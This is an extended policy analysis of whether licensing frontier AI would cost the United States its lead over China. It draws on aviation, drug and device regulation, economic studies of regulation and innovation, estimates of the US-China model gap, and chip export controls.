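Most people now proposing approval rules for AI have agencies other than the NRC in mind. Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse a release. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body under government oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. OpenAI's proposal includes an evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

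None of this has persuaded Washington. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI" because of the race with China, although officials privately admitted that a hands-off approach was untenable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside his company when he repeated them to Congress in December.

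The NRC, the FAA and the FDA work quite differently in practice, though *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats all three as versions of prior approval.

| | Reactors (NRC) | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each plant, before construction and before operation | Each design, then its production | Each drug, for stated uses |
| Main evidence | Analysis of possible accidents | Engineering analysis and test flights | Trials on growing numbers of people |
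| Who does the checking | Agency staff | Agency staff and, for many items, the maker's own employees | Agency staff, using the company's trial results |
| Nearest AI version | Permission to train | Tests of a finished model | Release to a few users first, then to more |

Aviation is the hardest precedent for opponents of licensing to explain, because it shows that the United States can license an industry without losing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that leaders of the early industry campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. Flying has since become more than 1,000 times safer, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) attributes partly to regulation. Boeing has operated under prior approval for decades and is still one of the world's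 two dominant makers of large airliners.

Aircraft certification is slow, however. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, though it was still developing the aircraft for much of that time. Two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people, and investigators criticised the FAA for leaving too much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. An AI agency in a hurry would also be tempted to leave checks to the developers, since they employ most of the people who understand the models.

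Drug approval takes even longer. Amodei estimates that a drug usually spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, mostly in trials, and in the same essay he asks regulators to move faster on drugs that AI helps to design. Afina and Lewis favour the drug model for AI because it allows a launch in stages. A developer could offer a model to a limited group of customers, collect evidence and then widen access. It would earn money throughout, which a company with an experimental drug usually can't do. Carpenter (2024), in a study of what FDA-style approval of AI would involve, was less sure and conceded that libertarian critics of the idea "may have it right".

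The FDA has a quicker procedure for flu vaccines, which need new strains almost every year. It approves the updated versions within months, without requiring new large trials, because the manufacturing process stays the same. An AI agency could similarly approve a developer's methods and then check each new model briefly. But the vaccine procedure depends on knowing that a new strain won't make the vaccine behave in an entirely new way, and AI developers can't yet promise that about their next model.

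## What studies of other industries show about regulation and innovation

We can't tell from Boeing's success under prior approval how much more aircraft makers would have invented without it. To estimate a rule's effect on innovation, economists compare companies or products the rule covers with similar ones it doesn't. Most of the studies below find that rules reduced innovation, though by very different amounts, and that much of the reduction was at small and new firms.

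### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that hires its fiftieth employee must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to the tax records of about 182,000 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with patents generally rose with firm size but dropped just below 50 employees. Owners who want to stay under the threshold have less reason to invent something that would make the firm grow.

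Firms of that size might differ from others for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the economists ran a second test on about 20,600 manufacturers that export. When foreign demand for a firm's products rose, the firm usually filed more patents two years later. The increase was much smaller at firms with 45 to 49 employees.

To get a national figure, they treated the rules as a tax τ on the profits of firms above the threshold. In their model the tax makes innovation rise more slowly with size among those firms, by a factor of

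(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The factor in the data was 0.949. With η at 1.5, a value from earlier research, the exponent is 2 and τ comes to about 2.6%. A tax of that size would cut total innovation by 5.7% and lower France's growth rate from about 1.7% a year to 1.6%.

The 5.7% is much less certain than the drop near the threshold. When the economists allowed for error in their estimate of the tax, the middle half of the results ran from about 1% to 10%. The calculation also leaves out whatever employees gain from the rules. The rules had no clear effect on the most-cited 10% of patents, which is the finding most relevant to AI. Firms may skip a minor improvement to stay below the threshold, but a major one is worth crossing it for. If AI developers behave the same way, a licence would discourage small upgrades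 more than breakthroughs.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires companies to protect that data, and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. It applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of total usage, so consumers probably missed few of them. The drop in new apps matters more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%,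 nearly as much as the total. This suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

The paper acknowledges that it had no control group, because developers all over the world serve Europeans. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere about equally, or something else caused the apps to disappear.

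Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google had removed the apps that disappeared from its Play Store in 2018. Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and carried out its first mass removal of outdated apps in 2018. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed level that spring.

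Google's purge is a good explanation for the apps that disappeared but a weaker one for the drop in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the flow of new apps also halved in Apple's store. Apple had begun rejecting apps built from commercial templates, which may explain part of that drop. The law probably had some effect, since in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

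Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European and American technology companies before and after GDPR took effect. The first version covered only four months under the law and found 17.6% fewer deals a week. The published version used data from 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1% fewer deals a month, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The reduction was 30.3% for companies up to three years old, and the effects were generally larger in the first six months.

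These figures measure the gap between Europe and America, which could exceed Europe's own loss. Suppose each had 100 deals and the law moved ten of Europe's to America. Europe would then have 90 and America 110, putting Europe 18% behind even though it lost only 10% of its deals. The gap is the right measure for someone worried about national leadership, but it would overstate how much investment the law destroyed. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, so a boom confined to America can't explain the gap. Still, investment deals are only an indirect measure of innovation.

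Jia and colleagues found that foreign investors' deals in European ventures fell by 22%, compared with 12% for investors from the venture's own country. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) later found that established American investors had also become less likely to lead funding rounds in Europe or to invest there alone.

Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade* provides the closest evidence on lost leadership. It reports that about 7% of the top 30 free apps in countries under GDPR shifted from native to foreign. Foreign apps had to obey the same law when they served Europeans, so they did not gain by escaping it. They may have come from larger companies that could more easily afford to comply.

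Jia and colleagues see a prisoner's dilemma in these results. A country may attract investment by keeping its data rules lax, even if all countries would be better off following strict rules together.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of licensing itself. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average. A company usually has to show that a Class II device is equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and causes a ten-month delay. Makers of Class I devices generally just register with the agency.

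The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, into a lower regulatory class. Rogers compared these types with several control groups, including devices with similar earlier patent records and devices that the FDA moved only years later.

| | Strict review to moderate review | Moderate review to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Device types | 12 | 56 |
| Patents per year | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not statistically clear in the preferred comparison |
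| New firms | Up 600% (device applications) | Up 72% (patents) |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The largest gains in innovation came from replacing a strict review with a moderate one, under which companies still needed permission to sell their devices. Ending the moderate review did less for innovation, so how demanding the review was seems to have mattered more than whether there was one.

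The 600% rise in new firms started from a very low base, about one firm per device type every ten years. But inexperienced companies clearly gained most. After the move to moderate review, the companies with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more.

Safety improved after moderate review ended, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence against injured patients, and they lost it when the review ended. Safety improved most at large companies, which had more to lose in court. This supports Amodei's view that obeying AI safety rules should not protect a developer from being sued.

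The safety figures are less reliable than the patent figures. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's database did not include manufacturers' reports until 1996, close to when many devices moved from moderate review to registration. Trends from before 1996 may therefore be of little use. Rogers also counted injuries per procedure for some devices and got similar results, but this corrects for changes in how often doctors used a device, not for missing reports. Fiedler also doubted that the findings apply to other Class III devices, because the ones the FDA chose to move were unusual.

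The results also depend on how long a type of device has existed. Rogers estimates that moving a device from strict to moderate review makes it safer only if its type is more than about 30 years old, and that moving it from moderate review to registration does so only after about 63 years. Both numbers are rough, and a year in medical devices is hardly comparable to a year in AI. But the explanation, that nobody yet knows all the ways a new product can fail, fits frontier models well. Rogers's evidence therefore supports making AI reviews cheaper more than it supports having no reviews.

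### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more innovative and more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the idea in 1995. They said companies overlook many profitable improvements, and that a rule that sets a target but leaves the method open forces them to look for these improvements. A company that adapts early may also be able to sell its solution abroad when other countries adopt similar rules. The standard objection is that companies would make profitable improvements without a regulator forcing them to.

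Economists distinguish a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that rules prompt some innovation, from a strong version, that the gains from this innovation outweigh the cost of complying. As Jia and colleagues note, a 1997 study by Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence that industries' patenting was related to their compliance costs, although higher costs were associated with more spending on research.

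In a later review, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Ambec, Cohen and colleagues judged the evidence fairly clear for the weak version and mixed for the strong version. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) that rules do encourage clean technology, but that the benefits don't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs. They also found that strict rules had only small effects on trade and on where companies invest, compared with other influences. The finding on trade and investment is more useful for the China argument, because a country can keep its lead even if a rule doesn't pay for itself.

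Outside environmental policy, Aghion and colleagues cite research which found that innovation increased when American states made it harder to fire workers, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to fire them. But another study of the same legal changes found that productivity and employment fell.

The design of a rule affects what companies invent. Before 1990, American law in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The economist David Popp found that inventors in those years made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. They improved the removal rate after Congress introduced tradable pollution permits in 1990, which made every ton removed worth money. AI regulators have no comparable unit of harm on which to base permits. If they require developers to pass a fixed set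 of tests, developers may mostly find cheaper ways to pass them.

### Civilian drones

Until August 2016 the FAA banned commercial drone flights without special permission. By then DJI, a company in Shenzhen, dominated the world market for consumer drones. Critics of the FAA link DJI's dominance to the ban, and they have some good evidence. In 2015 Amazon told the Senate that the agency had taken so long to approve tests of one drone that the design was already obsolete.

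But the ban restricted how Americans could use drones, whoever made them, so DJI's American customers faced the same rules as those of its Californian rival, 3D Robotics. Hobbyists were free to fly. DJI won largely on price and quality. It could buy cameras, sensors and batteries from the suppliers around Shenzhen that served the smartphone industry, and it cut its prices sharply after 3D Robotics launched a competing drone in 2015. 3D Robotics stopped making drones the next year.

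France legalised many commercial drone flights in 2012. Its leading manufacturer, Parrot, had been an early success in consumer drones, but it still lost to DJI and announced in January 2017 that it would cut about a third of its drone jobs. The American camera maker GoPro left the drone business a year later, blaming thin margins and a "hostile regulatory environment" in Europe and the United States.

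Manufacturing cost explains most of DJI's lead in consumer drones. Industrial policy probably explains less, since DJI was already ahead when Beijing published its Made in China 2025 plan. Regulation better explains slow American progress in uses such as delivery, where companies long needed individual waivers to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight.

### Early-stage drug trials

By some counts, more clinical trials now start in China than in the United States. Large Western drug companies also license many experimental drugs from Chinese firms. Regulation contributed more to this shift than to the one in drones, though mostly because China improved its own rules.

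An American company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objects. Chinese companies used to wait more than a year for permission. In 2018 China kept prior approval but added a deadline modeled on the American one, so a trial can now go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. It also hired many more reviewers and began accepting more foreign data. Chinese drug development then grew quickly, which is evidence that slow approval had been holding it back.

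China's rules are lighter for small trials led by a hospital's own doctors. The hospital can often start one once its ethics committee agrees, without applying to the national regulator, while American doctors generally need the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug. Companies can therefore get early results from patients sooner in China, especially for cell therapies.

Cost and industrial policy also helped. Trials are cheaper in China, and its huge city hospitals can recruit patients quickly. Local governments financed laboratories and start-ups, and in 2018 Hong Kong's stock exchange began admitting drug companies that had no revenue. So many changes came within a few years that no one can separate their effects with confidence.

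Many American companies run their first clinical trials in Australia. It lets most early trials begin after an ethics review and a notice to the regulator, and it refunds a large part of small companies' research spending. Strict rules at home can push work abroad to countries that are not rivals.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Most of these studies concern small companies, for which a fixed cost can decide whether a project goes ahead. Frontier developers are much richer. A strict device review costs $75 million on average, which would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026, but three-quarters of the money available to a start-up that had raised $100 million. Large developers would also soon gain the experience that made device rules less of a burden for established manufacturers. Regulation should therefore reduce innovation much less at the frontier than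 it did in apps or medical devices.

That reasoning applies to the cost of compliance, not to delay. App developers and contact lens makers were not trying to stay a few months ahead of a foreign rival, so the studies can't show how much a month's delay would hurt a frontier AI company.

The effect on new entrants is a more serious concern. If investors reacted to an AI licence as they seem to have reacted to the GDPR, they would cut their investment most in the youngest companies. The app data suggest that nobody could predict which of the lost companies would have become important. Anthropic, for example, was a new entrant as recently as 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded it.

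A rule limited to the largest training runs would spare most young companies at first, but a fixed compute threshold would cover more companies, including smaller ones, as computing became cheaper. Some would probably keep their models just below the threshold, like the French firms that stop at 49 employees, and established companies would face fewer challengers.

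## How large the American lead is and what safety rules would cost

The argument's fifth premise is that the American lead is small enough to lose. Most recent measurements put it between three and nine months, so the premise is sound. It is harder to say how much of that time safety rules would use up.

### How to count a lead in months

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, and often combine many benchmarks into one index. To turn scores into months, an analyst takes the follower's best model and looks up when the leader first had one as good. Let A(s) be the best score of any American model available by date s, and C(t) the best Chinese score on date t. The lead on date t is

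t − (the earliest s for which A(s) ≥ C(t))

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model's score of 337 matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

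A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and shrinks when the follower releases a better model, so an estimate depends partly on its date. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day, the model was only 52 days behind. Raschka found that two earlier open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at release.

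The calculation also takes months to reflect a sudden American advance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 368. The measured lag didn't change that day, because the date when an American model first reached 337 stayed the same. If no Chinese model reaches 368 until May 2027, the lag will turn out to have been six months.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's four-month figure, up from three months in October 2025, is an average that smooths out swings in the gap. A Mozilla report in September 2026 also put the gap at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

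Narrower tests show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in October 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later and may have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

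GLM-5.3 could do harm despite its six-month lag. Epoch's researchers had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The same method failed against Chrome.

Estimates differ partly because developers can see the questions on some tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. The most likely explanation is that makers of open models tune them to public tests more than other developers do. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate the American lead.

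The 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, measures the American lead as a percentage rather than in months. It put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. *US vs China*, an anonymous website, traces the figure to the March 2026 scores on Arena, where people compare two unlabelled answers and vote for the better one.

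Arena scores work much like chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, voters prefer its answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the top score was about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, but it is weak evidence about hacking or research, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast Arena scores rise. *US vs China* contrasts this lead with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. Those figures appear to come from tests of knowledge and programming, so much of the apparent fall may be due to the change of test.

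Sacks did not explain how he arrived at his estimate of six to nine months. The technology analyst Dan Wang gives the same range in *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. That range is longer than the general indexes suggest but fits the results in cybersecurity and on secret questions. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months as Washington restricts Chinese access to chips and American developers crack down on distillation.

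Unreleased models may explain some of the remaining difference. Suppose that American developers hold a finished model back for h₁ months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs for h₂. Then

true lead = measured lead + h₁ − h₂

If American companies wait four months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, a three-month lead measured by release dates means an actual lead of six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait.

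| Estimate | What it compares | Lead | Effect of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on a general index | About 3 months | Left out, so the true lead is longer if American firms hold models back for longer |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | The same, averaged, on a different index | 4 months | The same |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Left out, and developers have extra reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking |
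| AI Index, March 2026 | Votes on the best American and Chinese models | 2.7% | Mostly left out, since the public ranking covers models people can use |
| Sacks, June 2026 | Not stated | 6–9 months | Unclear whether he counted them |

The first three estimates compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with America. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so these estimates also measure China's lag unless a Chinese company has a better closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models on 3 December. American companies that want to download a model and run it themselves can therefore get one from China that is about three months ahead of the best American one.

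### Seven times the chips, a few months' lead

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in model scores. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl wrote that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. Bogaart and colleagues, who looked at where the chips are located, report that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

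Other counts of China's share are lower. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, which would raise the 5% to about 7.5%. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, and neither count includes those in China's share.

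Spending is similarly uneven. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington.

Chinese models trail American ones by months, but they would trail by about two years if their quality depended only on compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, the sevenfold American lead in compute equals 2.8 doublings, or about 25 months. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as copying published methods, distilling American models and getting more out of each chip.

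America's large advantage in compute may give it only a short lead, partly because no American company can use all of the country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the United States has five times as much compute as China but leads by only three to six months, and points out that both countries' chips are split among many users. A country with more compute can also use it to serve customers, which earns money but doesn't directly improve the next model.

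RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that compute matters more than model scores at any one moment, and predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In October 2025, Epoch AI still measured them as three months behind. The argument about compute has held up better than the prediction, because a country short of chips struggles to offer its models to hundreds of millions of people even when they are nearly as good.

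### Whose models people use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the China objection, thinks it is a mistake to focus on which country has the best model. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power as they spread through an economy, which takes decades. Britain and Germany made many of the important inventions of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain, according to Ding, because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine production in more industries.

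If Ding is right, a delay of a month or two at the frontier matters very little, and the quality of technical education matters a great deal. But his evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions in which people did all the inventing and adapting, so it may be a poor guide if AI systems can do much of that work.

Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, but others expect spreading them to be China's strength. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is that American firms lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms sell cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. China already leads in installing industrial robots, according to the AI Index. Zhou (2026) reports in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the survey's results were favourable to Chinese AI in the physical world.

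Chinese models have also spread within the United States. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

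Price is a large part of the attraction. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Willison notes that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. Customers would hardly notice the difference in performance on many routine jobs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation.

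Chinese developers earn much less than their models' popularity might suggest, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its maker. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That limits what they can spend on the next generation of models.

Whether American use of Chinese models counts as losing depends on what one means by diffusion. It may even help the United States by Ding's standard, because cheap models let more American firms use AI. Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, so by his standard every American customer of a Chinese model is a loss. A licensing rule that delayed American releases would do more damage by Sacks's standard than by Ding's.

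### Alexander's 1 to 2%

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. The estimate covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Alexander starts his calculation with the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests.

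| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Annual budgets of the two nonprofits | $5 million and $15 million |
| The same work at a company that pays higher salaries | $25 million |
| Cost of training GPT-6, as he expected it | $25–75 billion |
| Testing as a share of training cost | About 0.1% |
| With staff, complexity and delay included | 1% |
| A second round of rules: outside audits and location checks on chips | Another 1% |
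| American compute advantage after both rounds | 9.8 times China's, down from 10 |

The tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1% came from asking people at AI companies, and the second 1% is Alexander's guess. The percentage also depends on the size of the developer. For a company training a $1 billion model, $25 million is 2.5% of the cost, before counting staff or delay.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that measure, raising costs by 2% uses up log(1.02) / log(10), or about 0.9%, of the lead, which is between three and six days.

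Alexander also considers the possibility that his cost estimate is ten times too low and that ten such rules pass. Ten rules that each add 10% would double the cost of training and halve the compute advantage. By the same conversion, the United States would lose roughly four to seven months, enough to erase its lead under most estimates. Alexander accepts that costs on this scale could decide a close race, but he thinks decisions about selling chips to China matter far more.

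Alexander contrasts these rules with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which as passed required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks laws like that are more dangerous to American leadership, both because they apply to thousands of small users and because he expects China to compete mainly on applications. His view fits Ding's emphasis on diffusion.

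He even suspects that safety rules might help America. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect their models from theft, which could encourage them to keep Chinese spies out. The economist and blogger Rohit Krishnan answers that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that theft doesn't seem to drive Chinese progress.

### Krishnan's reply

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan's main objection is that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else. Researchers have to wait for evaluators, explain their plans to lawyers and change their schedules. He points out that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and says it slows the company by much more than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in American finance after 2008 and in aviation after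 the September 11 attacks.

Krishnan doesn't measure how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, and he grants that the company presumably thinks they are worth it. But his objection exposes a gap in Alexander's method. Adding 2% to the cost of training loses a few days once, since a slightly smaller compute budget can still grow as fast as before, while slower research shortens the lead every year. If friction made American research 5% slower, the United States would lose 0.6 months of its lead a year, and a six-month lead would last ten years. If research were 20% slower, the same lead would last two and a half years.

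No one has shown that the rules Alexander examined slow research by close to 20%. For disclosure and testing, his estimate of 1 to 2% is probably closer to the truth than Krishnan's comparison with Facebook. But his estimate can't be applied to licensing, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to wait for permission.

### Spending a six-month lead

A licence directly delays developers, and whether the delays add up depends on which stage of development it holds up. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead, both countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, and China doesn't slow down. One possible law requires a 30-day government review before a model's release but lets the developer continue its research. Another makes developers wait three months before every large training run, and work on the next model stops during the wait.

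| | Lead with a 30-day review before release | Lead with a three-month wait before training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6 months | 6 months |
| After one generation | 5 months | 3 months |
| After two generations | 5 months | None |
| After three generations | 5 months | China leads by 3 months |

In general, if r is the delay before release and w is the time that research stops in each generation, the public lead after n generations is

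6 − r − (n × w)

Under the release review, the lead inside the laboratories stays at six months, because developers can use a finished model internally while the government examines it.

The 30-day review shortens the public lead by at most one month. The loss would be smaller if developers already spent a month testing finished models and the government did its review at the same time. But by Raschka's estimate, one month is a third of the lead. If each generation of models had to wait three months, a three-month lead would be gone after one generation and a nine-month lead after three.

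The example is too pessimistic because it treats the wait as wasted time. Researchers could use it to prepare data, run small experiments and improve existing models. If half of the progress continued, w would be a month and a half and the lead would last four generations instead of two. Developers could also train fewer, larger models. That would reduce the time spent waiting, but each model would be a bigger jump from the last, which makes surprises more likely and defeats part of the purpose.

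If both countries impose the same pause, the delays cancel out and the American lead survives. For this reason, AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown. A release review is much easier to defend without China's agreement, because it doesn't put the lead at risk again with every generation of models.

Paperwork causes much less delay than either kind of waiting. In Alexander's estimate, both rounds of rules cause a delay of three to six days, while a single three-month wait is fifteen to thirty times as long. Whether an AI licence would cede leadership to China therefore depends more on when and how often developers need permission than on how long the forms are.

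### When AI speeds up the research

All these figures give every month equal weight. That will stop being accurate if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that made research three times as fast, a one-month delay would mean losing three months of progress at the old pace. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this possibility as central to the debate over American technology controls.

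A faster pace would hardly change the case for a 30-day review, which would still use up a sixth of a six-month lead, but it would make repeated waits much more harmful. Suppose a generation of models normally takes six months to develop. A three-month wait for each generation would raise that to nine months, and a six-month lead would disappear after two generations, or 18 months. If AI cut development to two months per generation in both countries, American developers would need five months with the wait, and the lead would be gone in ten months. Chinese developers with weaker models might not speed up as much, in which case the American lead would last somewhat longer.

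There are early signs that AI progress is speeding up. Scores on Epoch's capability index have risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 was above even that trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but that one model's score can't establish it. Faster progress could also shrink the American lead as measured in months, even if Chinese models came no closer in ability. An eight-point gap is four months when the index rises two points a month, but only two months when it rises four.

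People disagree about how much a lead of a few months would be worth. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, says that a large lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous. Krishnan thinks that losing the race would mean losing forever if AI becomes godlike, but ending up like Europe if AI is merely useful. A reader of his post disputed the first case, arguing that a competitor a few months behind would start improving itself a few months later and might overtake the leader if its methods improved faster, unless the leader used its brief advantage to shut others out, for example by buying up the chips.

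## Export controls on chips, satellites and reactors

The American lead in AI depends on China's progress as well as America's, and controls on chip exports are Washington's main tool for slowing China. The controls are also a form of licensing, because a company needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to ship an advanced chip to China and loses the sale if BIS refuses. They may therefore protect the lead better than light rules at home do, and they also show how an American industry fares when it needs a license to sell.

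### Four years of changing limits

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Its H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The 2022 US rule required a licence to export chips to China if they had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the processing power, slowed the connections, and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 to Chinese companies for about a year.

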